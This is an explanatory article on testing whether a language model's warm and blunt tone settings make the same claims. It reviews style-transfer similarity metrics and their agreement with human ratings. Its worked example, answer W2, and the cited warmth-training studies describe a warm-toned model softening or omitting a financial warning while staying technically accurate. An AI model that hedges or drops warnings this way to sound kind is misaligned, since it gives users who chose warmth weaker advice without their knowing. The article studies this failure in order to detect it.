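# Measuring whether warm and blunt versions of an answer make the same claims

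## What it means for two tones to say the same thing

A tone setting makes a language model answer more warmly or more bluntly. It can be an instruction the model receives before the conversation starts, an option the user picks from a menu, or a variant of the model that its developer trained to sound a certain way. The setting concerns the tone of the answer, not how politely or angrily the user asks.

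OpenAI added a menu of this sort to ChatGPT in December 2025, letting users choose more warmth, less warmth or the default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* states that with less warmth, the model should keep "the same response length and completeness" and sound more emotionally neutral. OpenAI writes on a second help page, about preset personalities such as Friendly, Candid and Efficient, that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates".

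Users who take this at face value will expect the same advice under every setting, but the advice in the company's own sample answers varies somewhat. When asked for job interview tips, the warmer sample recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler sample includes researching the company and checking the logistics, which the warmer one leaves out. When asked whether a raccoon could be taught to use a tennis racket, Efficient opens with "Possible but limited" and Candid with "not really", though the rest of their answers are more alike. When asked whether ants farm fungi, all seven personalities answer yes.

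A few examples on a help page don't measure how often answers diverge in use. The practical reason to test is that someone who reads only one of the two interview answers can't tell that the other gives different advice. If a warm setting turns a firm warning into a mild one, the people who chose warmth get weaker advice without asking for it.

Accuracy is related to making the same claims in both tones, but it is a different property. A model that gives the same wrong figure in both tones is inaccurate, but changing its tone has not changed the content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that models they had trained for warmth made more errors than the originals. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute such losses mainly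 to the training data.

### Content invariance

Take a question x and two tone settings t₁ and t₂, and write y(x, t₁) and y(x, t₂) for the two answers. The pair shows content invariance if every claim in y(x, t₁) has a counterpart in y(x, t₂), every claim in y(x, t₂) has a counterpart in y(x, t₁), and the two answers commit to each shared claim with the same strength. If C(y) stands for the set of claims in an answer, each tagged with its strength, the condition is

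C(y(x, t₁)) = C(y(x, t₂)),

where two claims count as equal if they mean the same thing, whatever their wording.

A claim is anything the reader could accept or reject. Advice counts because "do not sign the lease" amounts to the claim that the reader should not sign it. Praise and sympathy do not count here, though a different definition could include them.

The comparison has to run in both directions because an omission shows up in only one of them. If the warm answer drops a warning, everything left in it still has a counterpart in the blunt answer, so a check that starts from the warm answer will miss the omission. Strength needs a separate condition because two answers can address the same point with different certainty, as when one says "will" and the other says "might".

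The equation describes one pair of answers. A model usually words its answer differently each time, even in the same tone, and sometimes changes the substance too. A model as a whole is therefore content-invariant if its answers differ in content no more across tones than within one tone.

### One question, four answers

Someone with $7,500 in savings wants to open a café. She expects costs of $4,000 a month and income of $2,500, and asks whether to sign the lease. The $1,500 monthly shortfall would use up her savings in five months.

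| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| B (blunt) | "Your $7,500 of savings will be gone by the end of month five, because costs are $4,000 a month and income is $2,500. Do not sign the lease." |
| W1 (warm, same claims) | "What a lovely idea for a café. I know how hard it is to look at numbers when you care this much. Your $7,500 of savings will be gone by the end of month five, because costs are $4,000 a month and income is $2,500. Please do not sign the lease." |
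| W2 (warm, weakened) | "What a lovely idea for a café. I know how hard it is to look at numbers when you care this much. With costs of $4,000 a month and income of $2,500, money could get a little tight around month five, so you might want to take another look at the lease." |
| B-wrong | "Your $7,500 of savings will be gone by the end of month nine, because costs are $4,000 a month and income is $2,500. Do not sign the lease." |

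W1 adds social remarks that express an attitude to the café and its owner, making it nearly twice as long as B. W1 keeps all of B's figures and also its instruction, with "please" added in front.

W2 weakens some claims and drops others. It omits the $7,500. It changes "will be gone" to "could get a little tight", which describes an awkward month rather than an empty account. It also replaces "Do not sign" with a suggestion to take another look, which a reader could follow and still sign the lease that afternoon. The costs and income are correct, so a fact-checker would find no false statement in W2.

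A change of tone can also alter what the reader infers from a claim, even when the claim's wording stays the same. W1 and B contain the same financial sentence, word for word. After reading "what a lovely idea" in W1, the café owner may conclude that the plan is sound and only this lease is wrong, whereas a reader of B may give up on the café altogether. Neither answer states either conclusion. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning implicature.

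B-wrong has the same tone as B and differs from it in one word, but that word makes the main fact wrong, and its reader will budget for four months that she cannot pay for. W1 makes the same claims as B but looks quite different, so B-wrong and W1 are a hard pair for any automatic score. A score that rates B-wrong as the closer match to B is measuring resemblance rather than whether the claims are the same.

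### Three tools from language research

Many of the methods for such comparisons come from style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. In *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2022) give the example of formally rewriting "Come and sit!" as "Please consider taking a seat." They describe the task as modelling the probability of a rewrite given a source text and a target style, and distinguish it from generating text from a style alone, with no source sentence to constrain the content.

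A model with a tone setting falls somewhere between the two. It has the question, but no existing answer to rewrite. The model would have written W2 and B each from scratch, so neither is an original against which to grade the other. A tester of tone settings therefore has to check what each answer lacks that the other has, whereas style transfer researchers can check what a rewrite has lost from its source.

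Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2022), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, set out three criteria for a successful rewrite:

- Style strength is how far the text has taken on the requested style. Researchers usually train a classifier on examples of the style and let it decide.
- Content preservation is the degree to which the rewrite keeps the content of its source, apart from the requested change. The usual measures count shared words or compute some other similarity.
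- Fluency is whether the text reads as if a person wrote it. The common estimate is how well a language model can predict its words.

Researchers report all three measures because a system can score well on any one without doing the task. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged keeps all of the content and is perfectly fluent. Likewise, a "warm" setting that does nothing would pass a test for unchanged content, so a tester also has to confirm that the tone changed.

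Style strength and content preservation can rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on the style. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, examined five existing datasets in which people had rated rewrites for both. In a set of simplified sentences, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.709. In a set of rewrites that flipped the sentiment of a text, the correlation was −0.342, so rewrites with a larger shift in style tended to get lower ratings for content. Pauli and colleagues suspect that good rewrites tend to be good on every criterion and that big changes of style tend to damage content. For warmth, the correlation could be positive or negative.

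The second tool is natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling an ordered pair of texts. The label is *entailment* if a reader who accepts the first text would take the second to be true, *contradiction* if she would take it to be false, and *neutral* if she would conclude neither. Two-way entailment, where each text entails the other, is the usual formal stand-in for "same meaning".

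The label depends on the order of the two sentences. "Your savings will be gone by the end of month five" entails "money could get a little tight around month five", but the reverse pair is neutral, since a tight month need not empty the account. Because the definitions refer to a reader, the label also depends on how that reader would understand the sentences. A café owner would take "by the end of month nine" in B-wrong to mean that the money lasts until about then, so the right label for B and B-wrong is contradiction. In strict logic, B's sentence would entail the one in B-wrong, since savings that are gone by the end of month five are also gone by the end of month nine.

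Researchers use the third tool, correlation with human ratings, to decide whether to trust an automatic score. They collect pairs of texts, have several people rate each pair, average the ratings, and compute how closely the automatic scores follow the averages. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) uses three raters and Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 when scores and ratings rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient compares only the order in which the scores and the ratings rank the pairs.

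In an early example, *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) had three workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform rate 200 pairs of a source and its rewrite from 0 (not similar) to 2 (very similar). The Spearman correlation between their average ratings and the paper's content preservation score was 0.5656. The paper calls this high, but its square is about 0.32, so the two rankings shared only about a third of their variance. The workers were also rating similarity, not whether the claims matched, so a conscientious rater could give B and B-wrong a 2.

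A correlation also depends on which pairs are in the sample. Pauli and colleagues warn that a high correlation may be an artifact of the dataset. If few of the rewrites contain a content error, a score that misses such errors can still correlate well with human judgments.

### Where style ends and content begins

All of this assumes that we can tell which part of a text is content. Style transfer researchers mostly define content as whatever remains once the style is removed. For Pauli and colleagues, the content to preserve is whatever is "not attributed to the requested change", so what counts as content depends on the change requested.

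Jin and colleagues describe two ways to draw the line between content and style. The linguistic definition treats a text's meaning as content and features such as formality as style. The data-driven definition compares two collections of texts and treats whatever stays the same between them as content and whatever varies as style. Most recent work with neural networks uses the data-driven definition because the models learn from such collections. One odd result is that in a widely used set of Yelp reviews, which researchers sorted by star rating, whether the customer liked the restaurant counts as style.

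Tone settings have the same problem. Suppose a developer collects warm and blunt answers separately, and the warm ones happen to contain more hedges (words such as "might" that weaken a commitment). Hedging differs between the two collections, so it is style by definition, and a system that changes every "will" to "might" counts as preserving all the content. At the start of their survey, Jin and colleagues themselves use a speaker's degree of certainty to show why models need to handle style.

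Politeness looks like a safer case. *Politeness Transfer* (Madaan, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), which introduced politeness as a style transfer task, treats it as a style that can be separated from content. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Text Style Transfer* (2022) does the same and contrasts politeness with sentiment, where switching from positive to negative plainly changes the meaning. The separation is reasonable for the sentences in *Politeness Transfer*, which are requests and instructions from Enron emails. Its standard example turns "send me the data" into "could you please send me the data", and the sender wants the same data either way.

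It works less well for statements of fact. Troiano and colleagues illustrate politeness transfer with "You are wrong", which becomes "I think you might be mistaken". In the rewrite, the speaker says only that she considers an error possible, and the listener can accept that and still believe he is right. By the entailment test, the rewrite has lost the original claim, although the survey presents it as an ordinary example of a task meant to keep the main meaning.

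For a tone setting, it seems right to count the strength of a claim as part of its content. Many listeners who hear "I think you might be mistaken" from a tactful colleague do understand that they are wrong, so for them the survey's two sentences mean the same thing. But that depends on knowing the colleague and the habit. W2 makes the same change as the survey's example, with $7,500 at stake, and a person who asks a chatbot about a lease cannot easily tell whether "a little tight" is tact or an estimate.

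A list of "style words" will not show whether two versions make the same claims, because a word can carry both style and content. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) notes that some style transfer tasks rest on the assumption that each word carries only one or the other. "Might" in W2 carries both, since it makes the sentence gentler and also removes the warning.

Social remarks are harder to classify. The definition of content invariance excludes them, because otherwise hardly any warm answer could match a blunt one. But a tester could reasonably read "what a lovely idea for a café" as a judgment of the plan and count it as a claim. W1 passes if social remarks are excluded and fails if remarks like this count as claims, so the tester needs to choose a rule before scoring any answers.

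## Word-overlap and similarity scores from style transfer

Style transfer researchers took their first content scores from machine translation, where a score compares a system's translation with one a person wrote. In style transfer, the score usually compares a rewrite with its source. Someone testing tone settings can compare a blunt answer with a warm one in the same way. Each score is a single number, so even a good one doesn't show which claim has changed.

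### Shared words and word sequences

The simplest score counts the words that two texts have in common. Ignoring case and punctuation, B has 28 words, and 27 of them are also in B-wrong, where "nine" has replaced "five". Precision is the share of the second text's words that match a word in the first. Recall is the share of the first text's words that match a word in the second. F1 combines the two:

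F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For B and B-wrong, precision and recall are both 27/28, so F1 is 0.96. W1 contains every word of B, so its recall is 1, but it has 51 words, so its precision is 28/51 and its F1 is 0.71. The 23 extra words lower W1's score even though none of them changes a claim.

BLEU, which dates from 2002, also takes account of word order. It computes a precision pₙ for sequences of n words, from single words up to four in a row, and takes the geometric mean:

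BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short texts. It equals 1 if the text under test is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the length of the text under test and r the length of the reference. Many papers multiply the BLEU score by 100. With B as the reference, the wrong month in B-wrong causes mismatches in one of 28 single words, two of 27 word pairs, three of 26 triples and four of 25 runs of four, which gives a BLEU of 0.90.

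METEOR (2005) matches words by stem and by synonym as well as exactly. In its original form it weights recall much more heavily than precision, and it takes something off when the matches are scattered:

METEOR = [10PR / (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³]

P is precision, R is recall, and a chunk is a run of consecutive matched words in the same order in both texts.

| Compared with B | Word-overlap F1 | BLEU | METEOR (exact matches only) |
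|---|---|---|---|
| B-wrong (wrong month) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| W1 (warm, same claims) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| W2 (warm, weakened) | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

B-wrong ranks first in every column, so no cut-off on any of these scores would pass W1 and fail B-wrong. METEOR comes closest to scoring W1 fairly because it mostly measures recall, so extra words lower the score only slightly. But for the same reason, a warm answer with 22 words of bad advice in place of its 22 words of sympathy could still score 0.92.

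W2 correctly ranks last, but only because its wording is so different from B's. A third blunt answer could make B's claims in other words: "Turn the lease down. Spending $4,000 monthly while taking in $2,500 empties a $7,500 account within five months." Its F1 against B is 0.30, lower than W2's. W1 scored as high as it did because it copies B's sentence about the money word for word, which a model writing each answer from scratch will seldom do.

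BLEU also depends on which text is the reference. W1 scores 0.50 against B, but B scores 0.41 against W1 because the length penalty applies only in that direction. Neither the warm nor the blunt answer is the source of the other, so a tester who uses BLEU should compute it both ways.

### Vectors in place of words

Later scores replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "gone" and "spent" can count as a near match.

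Word Mover's Distance spreads one unit of weight evenly over the words of each text and computes the cheapest way to move the weight from one text to the other:

WMD = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ × d(i, j)

Tᵢⱼ is the weight that moves from word i of the first text to word j of the second, and d(i, j) is the distance between their vectors. The minimum is over all plans that use up all the weight in both texts. A smaller distance means a closer match. Between B and B-wrong, 27 of the 28 words can stay where they are, so the total is 1/28 of the distance between "five" and "nine". That distance is short because people use number words in similar contexts. Between B and W1, about 42 percent of the weight has to move, nearly all of it to the words of sympathy.

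BERTScore uses vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence, so the same word gets a different vector in a different context. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is paired with its best match in the other text, by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If uᵢ are the vectors of the m tokens in the first text and vⱼ those of the n tokens in the second, then

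recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

and BERTScore is usually the F1 of the two. In the basic version every token counts equally. "Nine" in B-wrong finds "five" in B as a fairly good partner, every other token finds its own twin, and the average stays close to 1.

A third approach gives the whole text a single vector, called a sentence embedding, and takes the cosine of the two:

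cos(v, v′) = (v · v′) / (|v| × |v′|)

*Style Transfer in Text* uses an early version of the content score. The score starts from word vectors of 100 numbers each. For each of the 100 positions, it takes the smallest, average and largest value across the words in the sentence, then joins the three lists into one sentence vector. Later versions get the sentence vector from a neural network trained to place similar sentences close together.

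Such a score can be high even for unrelated sentences. *Style Transfer in Text* reports that 2,000 random pairs of sentences averaged 0.609 for titles of papers and news stories and 0.863 for product reviews. A score of 0.9 between two reviews is therefore hardly evidence that they say the same thing. Two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they probably also score high even when they make different claims. A tester needs to know what unrelated or contradictory answers score before interpreting a 0.9.

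BLEURT replaces the fixed rule with a trained one. A language model reads both texts together and produces a vector h for the pair, and a final layer turns the vector into a score:

BLEURT(x, x′) = w · h(x, x′) + b

The developers first trained the model on millions of synthetic examples to help it generalise, as Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*. They then fitted it, along with w and b, to people's ratings of pairs of texts. Such a model could learn that a wrong month matters more than an added "please". Whether it does depends on what the raters paid attention to and how many of the training pairs differed in a single figure.

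### How politeness researchers used the scores

Madaan and colleagues had no matching pairs of plain and polite emails, so they built their training data from polite ones alone. They took more than 270,000 Enron sentences that a classifier had scored above 90% for politeness and removed polite phrases such as "please" and "you would like to". They trained one model, the tagger, to mark where the phrases belonged, and a second, the generator, to fill the marked places. Given a plain request, the two models add polite phrases and leave the rest of the sentence mostly unchanged.

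A method that leaves most words unchanged will score well on BLEU. On 800 test requests, Madaan and colleagues' new system scored 70.44 out of 100 against the source sentences, while the strongest earlier system they tested scored 11.83. The METEOR scores were 36.26 and 18.07. Ten judges rated 200 samples on a scale from 1 to 5 for keeping the content. They gave the new system 3.6 and the older one 2.9, a lead of only 0.7 of a point compared with a sixfold lead in BLEU.

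Some of the published examples change more than the politeness. "Yes, go ahead and remove it" became "yes, we can go ahead and remove it", which no longer clearly tells the reader to remove it. "Not yet-i'll try this wkend" became "sorry not yet-i'll try to make sure this wk", which replaces a promise about the weekend with a vaguer one about the week. Madaan and colleagues present the second example as a successful use of apology.

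They also showed how easily the automatic scores can go wrong. They added "but overall it sucked" to the end of positive reviews that a system was supposed to make negative, and "but overall it was perfect" to the end of negative reviews that it was supposed to make positive. This trick beat their real system on the same dataset in both style accuracy (91.3% versus 86.6%) and BLEU (61.44% versus 47.14%).

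In *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing*, Fu, Fussell and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) wanted the receiver of a message to perceive the politeness the sender intended, even if a translation program drops "please" or the receiver hears the wording differently. They listed 18 politeness strategies and used human ratings of Wikipedia discussion messages to give each one a weight. Thanking someone had a weight of 0.989, "could you" 0.454, "please" 0.230, hedges 0.131 and swearing −1.30. An optimiser then looks for a combination of usable strategies whose total weight is as close as possible to the intended politeness, and a language model writes them into the message.

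Fu and colleagues tried this on 800 messages to be translated from English to Chinese, and on 20 pairs of annotators who perceived politeness differently. On a scale from −3 to 3, the gap between intended and perceived politeness fell from 0.43 to 0.21 in the translation test and from 1.01 to 0.12 in the annotator test. Those gaps are predictions from the fitted weights, since no one rated how polite the paraphrases were.

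They measured whether the paraphrases preserved content using BLEU against the original message (67.0 and 68.8) and a check that the paraphrases kept more than 90% of the words that were not politeness markers. The human raters judged only how natural the paraphrases sounded, giving an average of 4.2 out of 5. One published failure changes "could you please add it?" to "could you add it for you?", which keeps nearly every word but makes no sense.

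In an appendix remark that matters more for tone settings than the scores do, Fu and colleagues note that deleting "just" almost always leaves the meaning intact. Deleting "could you" from "could you clarify?" does not, because the remaining "clarify?" could mean either "can I clarify?" or "can you clarify?" They therefore let their system replace "could you" only with "can you" or a similar phrase, and vice versa.

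They set no such limit on hedges. Their example of a hedge is "maybe some kind of citation is needed", and the system can add or remove that "maybe" to adjust the politeness. This changes the strength of the claim but would hardly change the BLEU score.

### Masking the style words

A rewrite has to change some words, or it would not change the style, and every score so far counts those changes as lost content. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* proposes a repair, which is to hide the style words before comparing. The method has three steps:

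1. Train a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the style of a text from its words.
2. Put the words with the largest weights, positive or negative, on a list of style words.
3. Replace every listed word in both texts with the same placeholder, and compute the score on what is left.

In the paper's example, a system turns a review that calls "the girls up front" incompetent into one that calls them amazing. After masking, both texts describe the girls up front as [placeholder] and differ only by the word "are", so the sentiment no longer affects the score. The team deliberately kept the list of masked words short, because any content word on it is left out of the comparison.

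Masking also helped the human raters agree. Three people rated how well each rewrite kept the content of a Yelp review, once with the style words visible and once with them masked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would produce), rose from 0.173 to 0.297, which is still low. People can find it hard to ignore the difference between "incompetent" and "amazing" even when the instructions tell them to.

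Sentiment suits this method because single words often express it, and a negative word usually has a positive counterpart in the same place. A warm tone has neither property. W1's warmth is in two whole sentences, and B has nothing in their place. If "lovely", "hard", "care" and "please" were on the list, masking them would leave W1's F1 at 0.71, since B contains no placeholders for them to match. Deleting them would raise it only to 0.75, because "I know how" and "look at numbers when you" would remain. To get W1 above B-wrong, a tester would have to delete both sentences of sympathy, which a list of words can't identify.

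The list can also hide the changes the test is meant to detect. If hedges are more common in the warm training answers, "might" and "will" can end up on the list, and masking them makes "your savings will be gone" and "your savings might be gone" identical. Negation can disappear in the same way. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* marks "n't recommend" as style in one sample review, which is reasonable if the task is to reverse an opinion. With that list, "I would recommend this lease" and "I wouldn't recommend this lease" would match almost perfectly.

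The paper predicts that any system will get low content scores for styles such as formality, where style words are harder to distinguish from content words than they are for sentiment.

### Agreement with human ratings

Early validation studies tested the scores on systems that are now outdated. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* used three models from 2017 and 2018 and 244 texts from each. On masked reviews, Word Mover's Distance had the highest average correlation with the ratings, at 0.483. A score built from the most extreme values of the word vectors came second at 0.464. METEOR reached 0.448, BLEU 0.429 and averaged word vectors 0.343. The margins of error were about 0.05, so the order of the top scores is uncertain. The paper gives no correlations for unmodified text, so it is unclear how much masking improved them. Where the raters judged masked text too, we can't tell from their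 ratings whether a score misses something that the masked words conveyed.

Lai and colleagues tested formality, which is closer to tone than sentiment is, because a formal rewrite is supposed to mean the same as its source. They took 40 informal and 40 formal sentences and collected rewrites of each from eight systems published between 2018 and 2021, which gave 640 outputs. Two of eight annotators rated each output from 0 to 100. Their content ratings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.86.

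The averages for individual systems show what BLEU missed. Lai and colleagues also scored a human-written rewrite of each sentence:

| Rewrites, compared with the source | Human content rating (0–100) | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated system | 92.4 | 0.608 | 0.880 | 0.851 |
| Human writers | 73.6 | 0.291 | 0.605 | 0.235 |
| A weak system | 50.9 | 0.610 | 0.739 | 0.189 |
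| Worst-rated system | 47.6 | 0.472 | 0.646 | 0.020 |

BLEU scores are nearly the same for the best system and one that the annotators rated 41 points lower. BERTScore separates those two but scores the human writers below the worst system. Only BLEURT ranks all four rows in the same order as the annotators, and it still scores the human writers much closer to the weak system than to the best one. The human writers reworded their sentences more freely, and a tester should expect the same from a model that answers a question in two tones.

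Lai and colleagues compared source sentences with paraphrases, formality rewrites and rewrites that reversed the opinion. The reversed opinions were closest to their sources on word-sequence scores, despite meaning the opposite, but far from them on trained scores such as BLEURT. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend trained scores for comparing a rewrite with its source, but they don't say what value a tester should aim for.

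They also found that the scores agreed less with the annotators when they compared only the best systems. That is a bad sign for tone settings, where errors are harder to detect. One of the 2017–2018 models turned a complaint about a building's management into "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management", which even a crude score can penalize. A current chat model writes two fluent answers that may differ in only one figure or one "might".

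The newest of these studies reports weaker agreement still for the task most like a change of tone. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, examined sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali and detoxification, the removal of abusive language, in English and Hindi. Their outputs came from GPT-3.5, two small open models and several older fine-tuned ones. These are the Pearson correlations with human content ratings for English, with the source as the reference:

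| Score | Sentiment transfer | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| BLEURT | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, prompted to rate content | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Best ensemble | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Vector scores did better than word overlap, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the ratings. Correlations also vary a good deal by dataset. BLEURT's correlation for detoxification was 0.18 in English and 0.62 in Hindi, so a tester can't assume a published correlation will hold for her own answers.

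Masking mostly lowered the published correlations, although the paper's text reports slight improvements. For sentence embeddings, the Pearson correlation fell in all five combinations of task and language, for example from 0.54 to 0.36 for English sentiment.

The ensembles are best read as an upper limit on agreement with the ratings. To build the one in the table, Mukherjee and colleagues picked the three scores that agreed best with the ratings for each task and language, tuned their weights on the same ratings, and took a weighted geometric mean. They call it an oracle because it was built using the ratings it is judged against. Its agreement was still only 0.28 for English detoxification, and a tester without ratings of her own could not set the weights.

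None of these correlations measures how often a score detects a single wrong figure in an otherwise faithful answer. Measuring that requires pairs with known errors, so Pauli and colleagues built a test set of planted errors.

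## Scores that take the requested tone change into account

A plain similarity score counts the requested tone change as lost content, so it falls as the tone shift grows, even when the claims stay the same. A developer who used such a score to choose among several warm settings would pick the least warm one.

Suppose an email reads "Send me the damn report by Friday." One rewrite is very polite and keeps the request: "Would you be so kind as to send me the report by Friday? I would be very grateful." Another is only slightly more polite and gets the day wrong: "Please send me the report by Monday." The faithful rewrite has a word-overlap F1 of 0.48 with the original, and the wrong one has 0.71.

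To avoid this, a score needs the tester's requested change as an input, along with the two texts. Researchers call such scores style-aware.

### A test set with planted errors

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Mind the Style Gap*, built 500 test pairs like the email example, in which the rewrite that changes the tone more is the faithful one. The paper is the published version of their meta-evaluation, but the figures given here are from the preprint. The paper covers more metrics than the preprint and uses a different correlation coefficient, so its numbers may differ, but its abstract draws the same conclusions.

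GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote most of the texts. Pauli and colleagues made the 100 politeness pairs in three steps:

1. They asked the model for impolite sentences of the kind people write in emails.
2. They had it rewrite the sentences to be very polite, and separately to be "just a bit more polite".
3. They had it put a content error into the slightly polite versions while staying close to the wording. The error was a substitution of key information, an omission, or a very short extra detail.

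They used the same method for 100 pairs each of catchy, persuasive and formal rewrites, and made 50 sentiment pairs and 50 detoxification pairs by hand.

Five crowdworkers in the UK then rated how well the rewrites kept their content, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The instructions said that a rewrite should not drop important information, invent anything or mix up facts, "except where necessary to achieve the requested change". That exception is reasonable for sentiment, where the opinion has to change. For politeness, a worker who thinks bad news has to be vague to be polite could give a softened sentence a 5. Their agreement on content was lowest for politeness, at 0.645, compared with 0.817 for formality.

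These are the Pearson correlations between each score and the human content ratings. The first two columns are averages over existing datasets, and the token-likelihood score is a new method from the same paper:

| Score | Older system outputs | Human-written rewrites | New test set | Politeness pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
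| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Token-likelihood score (8B model) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted as a judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

BERTScore did best on the older outputs but was almost useless on the new set. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was negative, so people tended to give lower ratings to the rewrites it scored higher. On the sentiment pairs, the correlation was −0.82, close to a perfect reverse ranking. On the politeness pairs, the correlations for BLEU, METEOR, sentence embeddings and QuestEval were too small to distinguish from zero.

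Pauli and colleagues suspect that the problem was hard to see in the older datasets. Older systems' successful outputs usually happened to stay close to the source, while their failed outputs differed more from it, so a score that measured only closeness would agree with the raters for the wrong reason. The problem doesn't show up in the human-written rewrites either, possibly because they contain few serious mistakes.

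Warm and blunt answers to the same question will also differ in much of their wording even when their claims are the same, so BERTScore's 0.28 on politeness is probably a better guide to how well it would work across tone settings than its 0.69 on the older outputs.

The new set has a weakness of its own, because the faithful rewrites all have a large style shift and the faulty ones all have a small one. This is deliberately hard for similarity scores, but a judge that gave higher content marks to politer sentences would do very well on the politeness pairs without checking any facts. Llama 3's 0.59 on the human-written rewrites, the highest in that column, is some evidence that it does more than reward politeness. A cleaner test would add very polite rewrites with an error and slightly polite ones without one.

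QuestEval (2021) tries to compare facts instead of wording. One model generates questions from one text, another answers them using the other text, and the score depends on whether the answers match. This is done in both directions. For example, the first model might use answer B, the blunt answer to the café owner, to generate the question "When will her savings be gone?" The answer found in B-wrong, the version with the wrong month, would be different.

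QuestEval's correlation on the new set was only 0.21, although its approach sounds like what a tester needs. One likely reason is that the original version compares answers by counting shared words. "The end of month five" and "the end of month nine" share four of their five words, so a wrong date can still earn most of the credit. A question generator may also produce few questions from instructions such as "Do not sign the lease", since it usually builds them around names, dates and other noun phrases.

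### A score from token probabilities

A language model can assign a probability to each token of an existing text, given everything that comes before it. Pauli and colleagues use these probabilities to measure how easily a rewrite could have come from its source. If the prompt contains the source and an instruction to repeat it, the model gives a word-for-word copy a very high probability and any change a low one. Used alone, this would be another similarity score that, like BLEU, penalizes changes in wording even when the claims stay the same.

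An instruction to rewrite the source more politely also makes "please" and "would you be so kind" probable. But it may make some words copied from the source less probable, because the model predicts that a polite rewrite would change them. An instruction to paraphrase accounts for ordinary rewording unrelated to politeness.

The score therefore runs all three instructions and keeps the highest probability for each token:

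score = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(p_style(yᵢ), p_paraphrase(yᵢ), p_repeat(yᵢ))

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the rewrite. Each p is the probability of token yᵢ given the source, one of the instructions and the earlier tokens of the rewrite. The logarithm of a probability is close to 0 when the probability is near 1 and gets more negative as the probability falls, so a higher score means a better match.

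Some invented probabilities for "Please send me the report by Monday" show how this works:

| Token | Repeat | Paraphrase | Rewrite politely | Log of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.9 |
| send | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Monday | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 |

The penalty for "Please" is small because the politeness instruction makes the word likely. The penalty for "Monday" is large because nothing in the source or the instructions leads to it. One instruction that makes a change likely is enough to keep its penalty small, so a planted fact gets a large penalty only if it is unlikely under all three instructions.

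Small models are enough for this, and they don't have to generate any text. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score reached 0.57 on the whole test set and 0.64 on politeness. A 3-billion-parameter version reached 0.47 and 0.53. According to the published abstract, the method agrees with people better than a judge of similar size does. When Pauli and colleagues averaged the scores for each system in Lai and colleagues' formality data, the 8B version ranked the systems in the same order as the human raters. But on the sentiment pairs, neither version's scores correlated significantly with the ratings.

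The formula has some predictable gaps for tone settings. One is that it can miss omitted claims, because they leave no tokens to score. The token after an omission may get a slightly lower probability, but a claim dropped from the end of the answer may leave no sign at all. Running the score in the other direction helps. W2, the weakened warm answer, omits the $7,500. If W2 is the source and the instruction is to rewrite it more bluntly, "$7,500" in B gets a low probability because the figure isn't in W2.

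Length is another problem, because one impossible word lowers the average far more in a seven-word email than in a full answer. Suppose, as in the table, that copied words have a probability of 0.99, an added polite word 0.40 and a wrong fact 0.001. Counting each word as one token, B-wrong would average about −0.26 against B, and W1, the faithful warm answer, about −0.42. The wrong answer would still score higher, because W1's 23 extra words each lower its average a little, while B-wrong has only one bad word among 28. A tester could look at the least likely tokens instead of the average, but an unusual, harmless word of sympathy could also be among them.

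For warm versions, the most important weakness of these scores is that they can miss softened claims. Polite writers hedge a lot, so an instruction to write politely makes "might" and "a little" more probable, as it does "please". If polite people usually say "money could get a little tight" when they mean that it will run out, W2 may score higher on a style-aware measure than on plain similarity.

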